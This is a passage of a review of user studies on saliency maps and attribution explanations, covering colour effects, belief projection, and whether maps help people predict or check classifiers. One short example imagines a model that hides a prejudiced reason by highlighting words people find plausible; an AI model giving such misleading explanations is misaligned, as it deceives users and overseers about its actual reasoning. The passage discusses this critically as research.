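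### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a word belongs to a phrase. A map might colour "New" deep red and "York" pale pink. Each word has its own attribution score, but few people think of "York" separately when they read about New York.

The researchers therefore compared neighbours that formed a phrase with the rated word, as in "ice hockey", to neighbours that were only adjacent to it. Two words counted as a phrase only if they formed a grammatical unit in the sentence and occurred together unusually often in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences.

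When the scores were random, readers rated a moderately coloured word as more important if the word to its left in the same phrase was redder. For example, a red "ice" made "hockey" seem more important. A redder unrelated neighbour on either side made a word seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues connect this to a finding in psychology that people tend to blend things when they attend to the whole and contrast them when they attend to the parts.

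With SHAP scores, only right-hand neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect. They pulled the ratings of pale words towards their own colour and pushed those of moderately coloured words away. The researchers think the difference arises because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other. In both experiments, neighbours affected the ratings and the effect depended on whether the words formed a phrase, but the results conflict on which neighbour matters and in which direction.

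These effects are also small and rather fragile. With random scores, the F statistics for the neighbours were between 0.5 and 1.5, and two of the three significant p-values were 0.038 and 0.049. With a different measure of how strongly two words belong together, the effect of left-hand neighbours within a phrase was no longer significant (p = 0.08), though the general pattern looked similar. Jacovi and colleagues ask whether maps should keep colouring single words at all. Their evidence justifies the question, but they did not test maps that colour whole phrases.

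### Bars and corrected colours

If the size of the coloured box makes long words seem important, a design without boxes should reduce the effect. In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues showed each participant 50 sentences with ordinary colouring, 50 with a bar for each word and 50 with corrected colours. The bars were separate from the text, and a long word's bar got no more room than a short word's.

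The effect of word length disappeared with bars, which is the best evidence that the effect was visual. If people had rated long words higher because long words tend to carry more meaning, they would have done the same with bars.

The bars did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected their fixed top and bottom to stop people judging words relative to one another. Bars also lowered ratings overall by 0.6 on the hidden scale, or less than half a rating point. The five medical experts tested by Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* found bars under words less helpful than shading.

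The other design kept the colours but changed them to cancel out the distortions. Schuff and colleagues took the statistical model from their first experiment and used it to predict how important a word with score *s* would seem in its actual sentence, **x**. They then predicted how important the same score would seem in a neutral reference context, and took the difference:

$$b = u(s, \mathbf{x}) - u(s, \mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}})$$

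The software makes a word paler if *b* is positive, which means people will probably overrate the word, and redder if *b* is negative. Each change alters the ranks of the other words, so the software adjusts the whole sentence many times, in smaller and smaller steps. In one example, it made "thanks" paler and the words around it redder.

The correction removed the gradual rise in ratings over the experiment. But it raised ratings overall by 1.1 on the hidden scale and replaced the old effect of word length with a different one, which the researchers consider equally distorting. Sentence length had no measurable effect on ratings of the ordinary maps in this experiment, but it strongly affected ratings of the corrected maps (F = 22). This is probably because the correction strengthens colours in long sentences, which suited the first group of participants but not this one.

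Correcting the colours is also objectionable in principle, because the map no longer shows the attribution scores. Two words with equal scores can have different colours, so a reader who compares them carefully will wrongly conclude that their scores differ. People also vary so much in how steeply they respond to colour that a correction suited to the average reader will be wrong for many individuals. Bars have neither problem, so they are the safer remedy where word length is the main worry.

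### Whether a patch fits an object

Importance is easy to read from coloured text because each word has a single colour. A heatmap over a photograph fades gradually, so the reader has to decide where the important region ends. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied this decision in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* by asking people whether a map fitted an object in the picture.

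One study showed people Grad-CAM maps drawn in three ways. The heatmap ran continuously from dark colours for low scores to bright colours for high ones. The contour map had five lines, like the lines of equal height on a walking map. The mask showed only the region that scored above a threshold, all at the same strength. Ninety people took part, 30 for each kind of map. Of the ninety, 41 were college students and the rest were recruited online.

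Each person did 60 trials. In each, they saw a photograph with the object outlined, alongside nine versions of its map, and picked all the versions that captured the object. The versions differed in settings such as the threshold of the mask or the range of scores that the colours covered. The number picked, from 0 to 9, measures how readily people accepted the map.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. A third of the maps marked too much, covering at least three quarters of the object but with no more than a quarter of the marked region on it. Another third marked too little, covering no more than a quarter of the object but with at least three quarters of the marked region on it. The rest partly overlapped the object.

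On average, people accepted 3.59 map versions that covered too much and 2.41 that covered too little. For the oversized maps, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. This is probably because people could ignore the faint outer areas of graded maps, whereas a mask gives those areas the same weight as the centre. As overlap improved, acceptance also rose about twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. So people use the gradations of colour, which supports the finding from experiments with text that they recover much of what the colours show.

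People can match a highlighted patch to an object when the patch fits the object closely. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, a 2026 study with 200 participants, people looked at heatmaps over photographs that contained at least two objects and chose the one the model was focusing on. One map that closely matched its object served as an attention check, and 98 per cent of participants got it right. Errors with maps that fit their objects less closely are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to understand that the coloured part is the important one.

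Zhao and colleagues also found that people more readily accepted near-binary maps, in which most scores are either high or low. This may be because moving the threshold hardly changes such a map, rather than because people prefer it. Its nine versions look much alike, so anyone who accepts one will probably accept the others. The researchers give a similar explanation.

The experiment gives little support for the idea that non-experts like dense graphics. They tolerated oversized maps, but a larger patch adds colour without adding information, and a graphic's density depends on how much information it contains. The preference for near-binary maps, to the extent that it is real, is a preference for simplicity.

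The instructions could also have produced the result. Participants were told to consider whether the marked region covered the object, stayed within it, and included its most characteristic parts. An oversized map usually covers both the object and its characteristic parts, while a map that covers too little stays within the object but may miss those parts. Some of the accepted versions were also no longer oversized, because people tended to choose higher thresholds for oversized maps, and a higher threshold shrinks the marked region.

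The prediction that people take more colour as more evidence remains untested, because Zhao and colleagues asked only how well the map fit the object. A person could accept a large coloured patch over a polar bear without having any opinion on the model's confidence that the image showed one.

### Colour scales

Schuff and colleagues used shades of red, but maps of photographs often use several colours. Visualization researchers have long advised against rainbow scales for this kind of data. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) argues that the best scale depends on the pattern people need to find. People looking for the odd one out among several plots did best with a rainbow scale when the difference lay in the overall distribution, and with shades of blue when it lay in a small local feature. The paper's explanation is that a rainbow scale adds bands of colour that are not in the data.

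These experiments did not use saliency maps. If the results also hold for saliency maps, a rainbow scale would help readers find the general area with the highest scores but would mislead them about its edge. They would see a border where yellow turns into green, although the scores fall smoothly.

Readers of heatmaps seem to look for areas more than single values. In *Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025), a study of ordinary charts, participants ranked conclusions about clusters well above conclusions about single points when they looked at heatmaps. They did not do this with line charts or dot plots. This is further evidence against the prediction that non-experts try to read exact values from the colours.

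In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested colour scales on actual saliency maps and proposed a model of how people understand these maps, called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). In this model, the reader first perceives the coloured parts, then comprehends what they stand for, and finally interprets them as a sign of how the AI model works. These steps depend on the map's legibility, readability and interpretability, respectively.

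The steps also depend on the reader. People's goals influence what they notice. They need some familiarity with heatmaps to comprehend a map, and knowledge of the subject and the AI model to interpret it. For example, a reader looking at a map for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, might fail to make out pale yellow on white, or see a red patch clearly but think that red means danger. Another might know that red marks a high score and still wrongly conclude that the model must have identified the fish correctly.

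To test the model, Labarta and colleagues asked 455 online workers in March 2025 to judge 16 images with heatmaps. For each image, they decided whether the AI's answer was correct and rated their own confidence, effort and efficiency. Everyone saw three colour scales. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer scale from blue to red, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-blindness, runs from dark blue to yellow. Impaired vision was reported by 78 participants, 55 of whom were colour-blind.

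Participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 73 per cent. They accepted about 70 per cent of the AI's correct answers and about 67 per cent of its wrong ones, so the maps gave them almost no help in telling the two apart. More than half described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced, so inexperience does not obviously explain the result, and many of them may not count as non-experts.

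People with impaired vision were no less accurate than other participants on any of the colour scales, but they reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The gap in efficiency was 0.25 with BWR, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm, on a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 means everyone in one group scored above everyone in the other. Labarta and colleagues conclude that an accessible colour scale did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

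That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared the two groups within each scale but did not test the scales against one another. The differences between 0.25, 0.52 and 0.69 could therefore partly be chance. Some of the p-values also seem too large for the stated number of participants. For Cividis, the researchers report a gap in confidence of 0.46 and a p-value of 0.0016, but the p-value should be far lower if all 455 people contributed. The comparisons for Cividis and Coolwarm may therefore rest on many fewer people.

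Labarta and colleagues also see the results as support for CUE. They had treated effort as a measure of perception, confidence as a measure of comprehension and accuracy as a measure of interpretation, and they argue that trouble seeing the colours affected the later steps. But accuracy was near chance for everyone, so poor perception could hardly have lowered it. Someone who read the colours perfectly could also have done badly, because a saliency map does not show whether the model is right. CUE is still useful as a list of the points where reading can fail. To test whether a colour scale causes such a failure, researchers could show the same map in different colours and ask how important a marked part was to the model, as Schuff and colleagues did with words.

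## A theory of how readers interpret a map

In the experiments with coloured text, people's own views probably affected how they rated emotional words. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, give the reader's own view a much larger role. On their theory, people who know nothing about a model expect it to decide as they would, a habit called belief projection. People similarly assume that strangers share their tastes and opinions until they learn otherwise. When people see the model's saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose imagined map looks most like the real one.

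### The theory in three formulas

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(c\mid \mathbf{e},\mathbf{x})=\frac{P(c\mid \mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{e}\mid c,\mathbf{x})}{\sum_{c'}P(c'\mid \mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{e}\mid c',\mathbf{x})}$$

Here **x** is the photograph, **e** is the map and *c* is a label the model might have given, such as "toaster". The prior, $P(c\mid \mathbf{x})$, is how strongly the reader expects that label before seeing the map. The likelihood, $p(\mathbf{e}\mid c,\mathbf{x})$, is how likely the reader would be to give this map as the reason for that label. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every available label $c'$, so that the reader's beliefs after seeing the map, $P(c\mid \mathbf{e},\mathbf{x})$, sum to 1.

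The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to $\mathbf{e}^P$, the map the reader would draw for label *c*:

$$p(\mathbf{e}\mid c,\mathbf{x})=\lambda\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}^P))\big]$$

The number λ, which is always positive, sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that people's readiness to generalise from one thing to another falls off in this way as the two become less similar. For the similarity itself, Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity:

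$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}^P)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}}$$

where *i* runs over the pixels, $e_i$ is the map's score at a pixel and $e_i^P$ is the drawing's score there. The top line is large when the same pixels score highly in both, and the bottom line cancels differences in overall strength. The result is 1 for two identical patterns and 0 for two that don't overlap.

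The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks the model probably called a photograph "toaster" (0.7) but may have called it "quill" (0.3). The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region the reader would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would mark for a quill, and λ is 4.

| Label | Belief before the map | Similarity | Likelihood | Belief × likelihood | Belief after the map |
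|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Quill | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The map is about 7.4 times as likely for "quill" as for "toaster", enough to reverse the reader's opinion. With λ at 1, the same map would raise the reader's belief in "quill" to only 0.41.

Only the difference between the two similarities matters. A map with similarities of 0.1 and 0.6 would persuade the reader just as much, although it fits both drawings worse. A map that resembles neither drawing would not persuade the reader either way. A real reader might take such a map as a sign that the model was confused or had seen some third object, but the formulas, as Yang and colleagues tested them, allow only two labels.

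### The test

The test was a forward simulation with 89 photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had classified 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the model had given. One was always the correct label. If the model had made a mistake, the other was the label it had given. If not, the other was a label that the model tends to confuse with the correct one.

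Forty-one people did this without maps and 46 with them. To make a map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random patterns of soft patches and recorded the probability the model assigned to its label each time. They then averaged the patterns, giving more weight to those that kept this probability high.

Two more groups marked regions of the photographs by hand, 65 people for the correct labels and 72 for the alternatives. The researchers used the averages of these drawings as a proxy for the maps that readers would imagine. They took the prior from the answers of people who saw no maps, then fitted λ, the only adjustable number, to the answers of people who saw maps.

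Without maps, people expected the model to give the correct label in 73 per cent of trials. The table shows how often their predictions matched the model's answers, as calculated from the researchers' regressions.

| | Match without maps | Match with maps | Match with maps, as the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Model wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

So the maps helped people notice mistakes, though people did slightly worse when the model was right. The maps probably did not simply confuse people into guessing, because enough guessing to raise the match from 33 to 47 per cent on the mistakes would also have lowered it from 86 to about 56 per cent on correct answers.

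However, the maps provided limited help. Even with them, people predicted the model's mistakes less often than they would have by tossing a coin. On 33 of the 89 images, the maps made people's predictions match the model's answers less well. One reason, which Yang and colleagues had anticipated, is that a model sometimes relies on odd features even when its answer is right.

The maps' overall benefit also depends on the model having been wrong on two thirds of the images. If the effects were the same for a more accurate model, the 14-point gain on its mistakes and the 3-point loss on its correct answers would cancel out at an accuracy of about 82 per cent. Above that, the maps would make people's predictions slightly worse overall. This figure is uncertain because the estimate of the loss is imprecise.

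### How much of the prediction comes from the map

Across the 89 images, the theory's predicted matches correlated with the observed ones at 0.86. This correlation overstates the theory's success because its prior consists of other people's answers about the same images, and those answers alone separate most of the images on which people match the model from those on which they don't. Yang and colleagues had registered their six hypotheses but had not planned this analysis in advance.

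Their comparisons with simpler models are more informative. The most important of these models ignores the map and predicts that people will answer as if they hadn't seen it. The match changed by only 8 points on average between the two groups, with a standard deviation of 17, so this model's mean squared error was about 0.035. The full theory reduced that error by 0.014, or about two fifths. Some of the remaining error must be chance, since each percentage comes from only 41 or 46 people.

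Another rival model keeps the drawings but replaces cosine similarity with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences between map and drawing. The full theory beat it by 0.005 (p = 0.02). Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people compare features rather than pixels, but they also rescaled the maps differently for the two models, which could explain a gap this small.

The last alternative replaces the exponential with a curve that is symmetrical about a similarity of 0.5, so a map that closely resembles the reader's drawing counts no more than one that doesn't resemble it at all. It performed about as badly as ignoring the map. This shows that greater similarity shifts belief in one direction, but it is only weak evidence that the exponential is the right curve.

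The drawings are the weakest part of the test. Yang and colleagues asked one group to enclose the object named by the correct label, and the other to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to". Only the second group had to give a reason, so the drawings for correct labels may just be outlines of objects. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the correct labels, because their drawings were too far from the group's average. They had planned a stricter rule, which gave the same correlation of 0.86. Under either rule, the drawings represent readers with typical ideas, and other readers may see the same map quite differently.

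Applying the theory to a new photograph requires many people to draw regions for every label in question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theory hard to use on a large scale, and that they tested it only on images, not on text or tables.

### Projection, or faith in the machine

People may have expected correct labels 73 per cent of the time simply because they think AI is accurate, so the finding doesn't prove that they projected their beliefs. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tend to overestimate how well AI systems perform relative to themselves, and someone who thinks this way would also pick the correct label.

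*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier and larger experiment, with 631 participants and a similar task. The more familiar the two categories were, the better people predicted the model's correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes. Maps weakened both effects. The researchers conclude that people expect the model to succeed where they find the task easy themselves.

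But readers would produce the same pattern if they assumed that the model is always right, rather than that it thinks as they do. In a task with a correct answer, both assumptions lead readers to predict the label they themselves believe is correct. They will usually be right about a barn or a flagpole, but will often have to guess between two breeds of terrier.

To tell them apart, researchers need questions on which reasonable people differ. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how generous to be. People made each choice for themselves and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who preferred an option tended to expect the AI to prefer it too. They projected about as much onto the AI as onto other people, and experience with AI made no clear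 difference. So people do project their beliefs onto machines, although this experiment involved no maps, and a chatbot seems more like a person than an image classifier does.

### Readers who learn from feedback

Projection should matter less once readers have seen how a model behaves. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) offers a rival account for this situation, which is that people remember earlier cases and the model's answers to them. The researchers used tables of data and chose topics on which participants would have few opinions of their own. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting, for example, whether a model would rate a wine as high or low quality from five of its properties. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer.

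Some students saw attribution scores as bars pointing towards one answer or the other, and all of them came to use the same sensible method of roughly adding up the bars. Other students saw only how important each of the wine's properties was, without a direction, and they used several methods. One ignored the properties themselves and looked only for patterns in the importance scores, such as whether vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol.

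In a larger study with 335 online participants, the researchers inferred each person's method from their answers. When participants saw undirected scores, 22 to 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset, best fitted a method that ignored the scores. CoAX generally matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did. But when people saw directed bars, a small neural network fitted better than CoAX on a measure that penalises complexity (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better).

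Bin Rawshan and colleagues didn't test their account against that of Yang and colleagues, and the two may describe different readers. A person who sees a single map in an app has no earlier cases to remember and can compare the map only with their own ideas. The result about direction may still apply to pictures. Grad-CAM discards negative scores, so its maps resemble the undirected bars, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspect this makes them harder to interpret.

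### Who marked the text, and why

Someone who finds highlighted sentences in a second-hand textbook will wonder why the previous owner marked them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) suggests that readers may think the owner marked definitions, things that are easy to forget, unclear passages to look up later, or claims the owner disagreed with. The reader's guess affects what they take from the highlighted words.

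*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people ask the same question about words highlighted by a model. The paper calls the answer a social attribution, meaning that the reader credits the model with a human-like intention. In a 1944 experiment, people ascribed emotions and aims even to simple moving shapes.

Readers take a highlight as either a summary or evidence, depending on what they assume the model intended. A model would make a summary before deciding, but would pick out evidence afterwards to support its decision. Only a summary implies that changing the unhighlighted words would not affect the decision.

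Jacovi and Goldberg examined models that appear to fit the summary reading. One part of the model selects some words, and another part makes the decision from those words alone. Yet a separate classifier trained only on the positions of the selected words predicted the decision on film reviews up to 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This shows that the selecting part may already have made the decision, in which case the highlighted words would be neither an accurate summary nor the actual evidence for it. The result doesn't prove that the model used the positions as a code.

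Jacovi and Goldberg think readers can assume less about maps with graded colours. Such a map may offer evidence, or indicate that one part is more important than another, without implying that the red parts would be enough by themselves. This is close to the intended reading.

A reader can also understand the purpose of a highlight but misjudge how the model interpreted the highlighted word. Suppose a model rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican". Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues point out that the reader has to guess whether the model treated the word as a nationality or as a kind of food, and therefore whether to compare it with "Indian" or "fish". Under Yang and colleagues' theory, readers would fill in their own reason.

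Neither paper on social attribution tested readers. Jacovi and Goldberg assume that people always look for an intention. A researcher could check this by showing all participants the same highlighted text, but telling half that the model chose the highlighted words before making its decision and half that it chose them afterwards. The researcher would then ask both groups what would happen if the unhighlighted words changed.

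### When a map looks truthful

Fox and Scott noticed that beginners expect a good graphic to reflect the truth. If readers project their beliefs, a saliency map will look truthful when it resembles their own reasons. The formula for a reader's belief includes the map's similarity to the reader's drawings but not the map's faithfulness, so an unfaithful map that neatly covers the toaster will persuade readers as much as a faithful one.

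Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that rates a film review as negative because it contains the word "Iran". Its developers have trained it to highlight the words that people would choose, so it highlights "disappointed". The reader sees an understandable reason and never learns about the prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unethical to aim for explanations that people find convincing, although researchers often score highlights by how closely they match human ones.

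Human reasons are sometimes a good guide to a model's. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared maps of where people looked with maps computed from the models. The human maps were less faithful than the computed ones for models that classify images, but usually more faithful for models that locate objects in a scene. A reader can't tell from the map whether their own reasons match the model's.

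It is less clear whether a familiar-looking map also makes people trust the model. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) found that people underestimated an image-classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. But in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), obviously faulty maps did not significantly reduce people's reliance on a model's guesses, though the estimates do not rule out a modest effect. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) likewise found that the type of map had no significant effect on trust or satisfaction, even though some of the maps were made by people.

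These experiments measured general attitudes or reliance, whereas Yang and colleagues predict which answer a reader thinks the model gave. They used one method for all their maps and did not vary faithfulness. To test the theory directly, researchers could take the photographs that the model got wrong and replace each map with a red patch over the object that the correct label names. If the theory is right, people will become more confident that the model answered correctly.

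## Experiments on using the maps to predict or check a model

Someone who reads a map's colours correctly may still be unable to use the map. People usually look at a map to predict what the model will do next or to check whether its answer is right, and researchers have tested whether maps help with either. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they gave participants different tasks.

### Curves that nobody can judge by eye

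Photographs are awkward to use in such tests because people can often reach the right answer through belief projection before they look at the map. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by using artificial time series, which look like the wavy line on a temperature chart. They asked 200 people to predict whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and a total of 66 across the four groups reported a technical background.

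The researchers made each line by letting 200 points drift up and down at random, then adding a peak (for Class A) or a valley (for Class B) to 30 neighbouring points at a random position. The drift also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily pick out the one that mattered. There was no real AI. Its supposed answer was the class the researchers had used to build the line, so they knew exactly what a faithful map should highlight.

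Participants could not rely on intuition either, because the axes had no labels and the classes had no meaning. They had no reason of their own to prefer A or B, which ruled out belief projection.

A band of colour over the line marked the part that had supposedly decided the answer. In one group, the band lay exactly over the added peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the peak or valley. They call this percentage correctness, meaning faithfulness. Even a fully faithful map didn't show whether the deciding part was a peak or a valley, so someone who looked only at the colours would get about half the answers right and had to study the line underneath to do better.

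Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap of map and deciding part | People | Mean accuracy (chance is .500) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, but the experiment did not establish how much of it readers need. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points between 100 and 85 per cent overlap, with a confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a fall of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20, would be meaningful. They could neither confirm nor rule out a fall that large, so they call this result inconclusive. Accuracy fell significantly, by a further 8.1 points, between 85 and 70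 per cent overlap.

Accuracy hardly changed between the 70 and 55 per cent groups, which Baer and colleagues take as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70. But accuracy in the 70 per cent group was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall. A steady decline that ended at chance would have looked much the same. The experiment also had no group without maps, so the results don't show whether the shifted maps misled people or just failed to help.

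The averages don't show how unevenly the participants performed. With fully faithful maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, a score that guessing would produce about once in 170 attempts. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

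### Predicting without knowing the rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 51 who saw fully faithful maps, only 14 mentioned local peaks or valleys, 31 named something else, such as the line's overall trend or the position of the coloured band, and six named no pattern in the line. Across the four groups, 23 people wrote only about the colours, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They described the map correctly but did not say what the AI found in those areas.

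Some people could predict the AI's answers but not explain them. Of the 23 high scorers with fully faithful maps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. People who named the right pattern usually predicted well, as 12 of the 14 were high scorers. The link was weaker at 85 per cent overlap, where only eight of the 17 people who named the pattern scored that well.

A high score in this experiment is good evidence that a person learned something from the maps, because neither knowledge of the subject nor trust in the AI could have produced it. But the person may have learned only that lines with a certain shape under the colour tend to belong to Class A. That would let them predict the next line's class, but perhaps not what would happen if someone flattened the peak. Others may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the shapes are abstract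 and unfamiliar. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single written answer.

A person could read the colours perfectly and still fail to work out the rule from 20 examples, so a low score is not evidence that they misread them.

People's ratings of their own understanding did not predict their scores well. With fully faithful maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of the 70 per cent group and 37 per cent of the 55 per cent group, although both groups scored close to chance. Ratings rose with accuracy only in the fully faithful group, where the correlations were only .28 to .43.

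Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, study features, which are patterns that a vision model responds to internally. They test separately whether people can predict where a feature will respond in a new image and whether they can describe what it represents. In a related project, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) gave people importance maps and a picture illustrating the feature. Features were consistently harder to predict in self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and in general-purpose foundation models than in models trained on labelled images. Both projects concern parts of a model, so a person could do well on these tests and still be unable to predict the model's final answer.

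### Cats, horses, leaves and foxes

When a task uses familiar photographs, people can draw on what they see in them as well as on the map. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Participants had to have a technical background, and the researchers did not control for knowledge of machine learning, so some may not count as non-experts.

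Participants saw each photograph alongside 12 similar examples and the network's results for them. The network had found the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples. No participants saw a map for the photograph itself, so they had to work out from the examples what the network responded to and apply that to the new photograph.

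People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one of the 14 photographs. Someone who always predicted that the network would report the animal would have scored 71 per cent, because it did so in ten photographs and was wrong in four of those. Participants could not have known this, but it shows that a score above 50 per cent need not mean much when one answer is more common than the other.

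Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. Their predictions implied that it would be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right on six of the 14 photographs, or 42.9 per cent. Across all participants, predictions were correct 79.4 per cent of the time when the network was right, 46.9 per cent for false alarms and 36.7 per cent for misses.

In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give different figures for how often people correctly predicted the network's errors, 49.2 per cent for false alarms and 43.8 per cent for misses. These seem to describe only the people who saw maps. If so, people without maps were right about 45 and 30 per cent of the time, and both groups were right about 79 per cent of the time when the network was right. Nearly all of the maps' benefit would then have come from photographs the network got wrong, and most of it from those where the network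 missed an animal. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test of belief projection. But Alqaraawi and colleagues used only four photographs of each kind of mistake, and they warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about them.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9 per cent of the features listed by people with maps were parts a map could highlight, such as a horse's legs or tail. Without maps, the figure was 54.6 per cent, and people more often mentioned the background or colours. Noticing these parts may not help much, because blur or poor lighting can also affect a network's answer, and a map cannot highlight either. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, so it could not show what the network had failed to find. *Understanding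 the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), a later thesis, also concludes that maps help people predict a network's results "only moderately".

Maps can help more when the location of the evidence reveals the classifier's answer. In experiments reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 online workers studied photographs with an image classifier's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new photographs without maps. The maps helped people predict a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and one that distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help people predict a classifier that often confused two kinds of fox.

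A red patch on the background surprises people who expect a classifier to rely on the animal, and immediately suggests that it uses a different rule. On a leaf, a patch can show a beginner which part differs between the two kinds. But a red patch on a fox doesn't show what the classifier detected there, and the maps probably looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

Maps can fail to separate similar classes because the model's internal representations of them overlap, at least in models that match images to written labels. *Disentangling Hallucinations* shows that if a photograph contains a dog and the user asks for a map of "cat", that map includes a fainter copy of the map for "dog". The more alike the representations of the two labels are, the stronger the copy. When the researchers removed this shared part, participants became better at telling which class a map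 was about, and also more confident and trusting. This may not explain why the maps in the fox experiment failed, because the classifiers there were of a different kind. The participants in *Disentangling Hallucinations* also identified the subject of a map, which is easier than predicting what a model will decide.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* also compared several methods of making maps and found that those with better computed faithfulness scores were not clearly more useful to people. Real methods differ in detail and neatness as well as in faithfulness, and Baer and colleagues point out that the differences in the methods' faithfulness scores are often small. This may explain the apparent conflict with the results from the artificial curves. Kares and colleagues compared three methods and likewise found that the best one depended on whether they used computed scores,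 people's performance or people's ratings. Faithfulness made a clear difference when researchers changed it by a large amount and kept everything else the same, but a customer choosing between two apps can't compare them that way.

### Checking the model's label

The worried customer with a photograph of a mole already has the app's answer and needs to know whether to believe it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this kind of judgement with 320 lay participants. Each person saw a photograph with the network's label and its confidence in that label, and decided whether the label was correct. About half judged everyday images, and the rest judged dog breeds.

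One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw maps, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's score for the label. Another group saw a map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network. Instead of a map, the last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had made tiny changes to the remaining third to fool the network.

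| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

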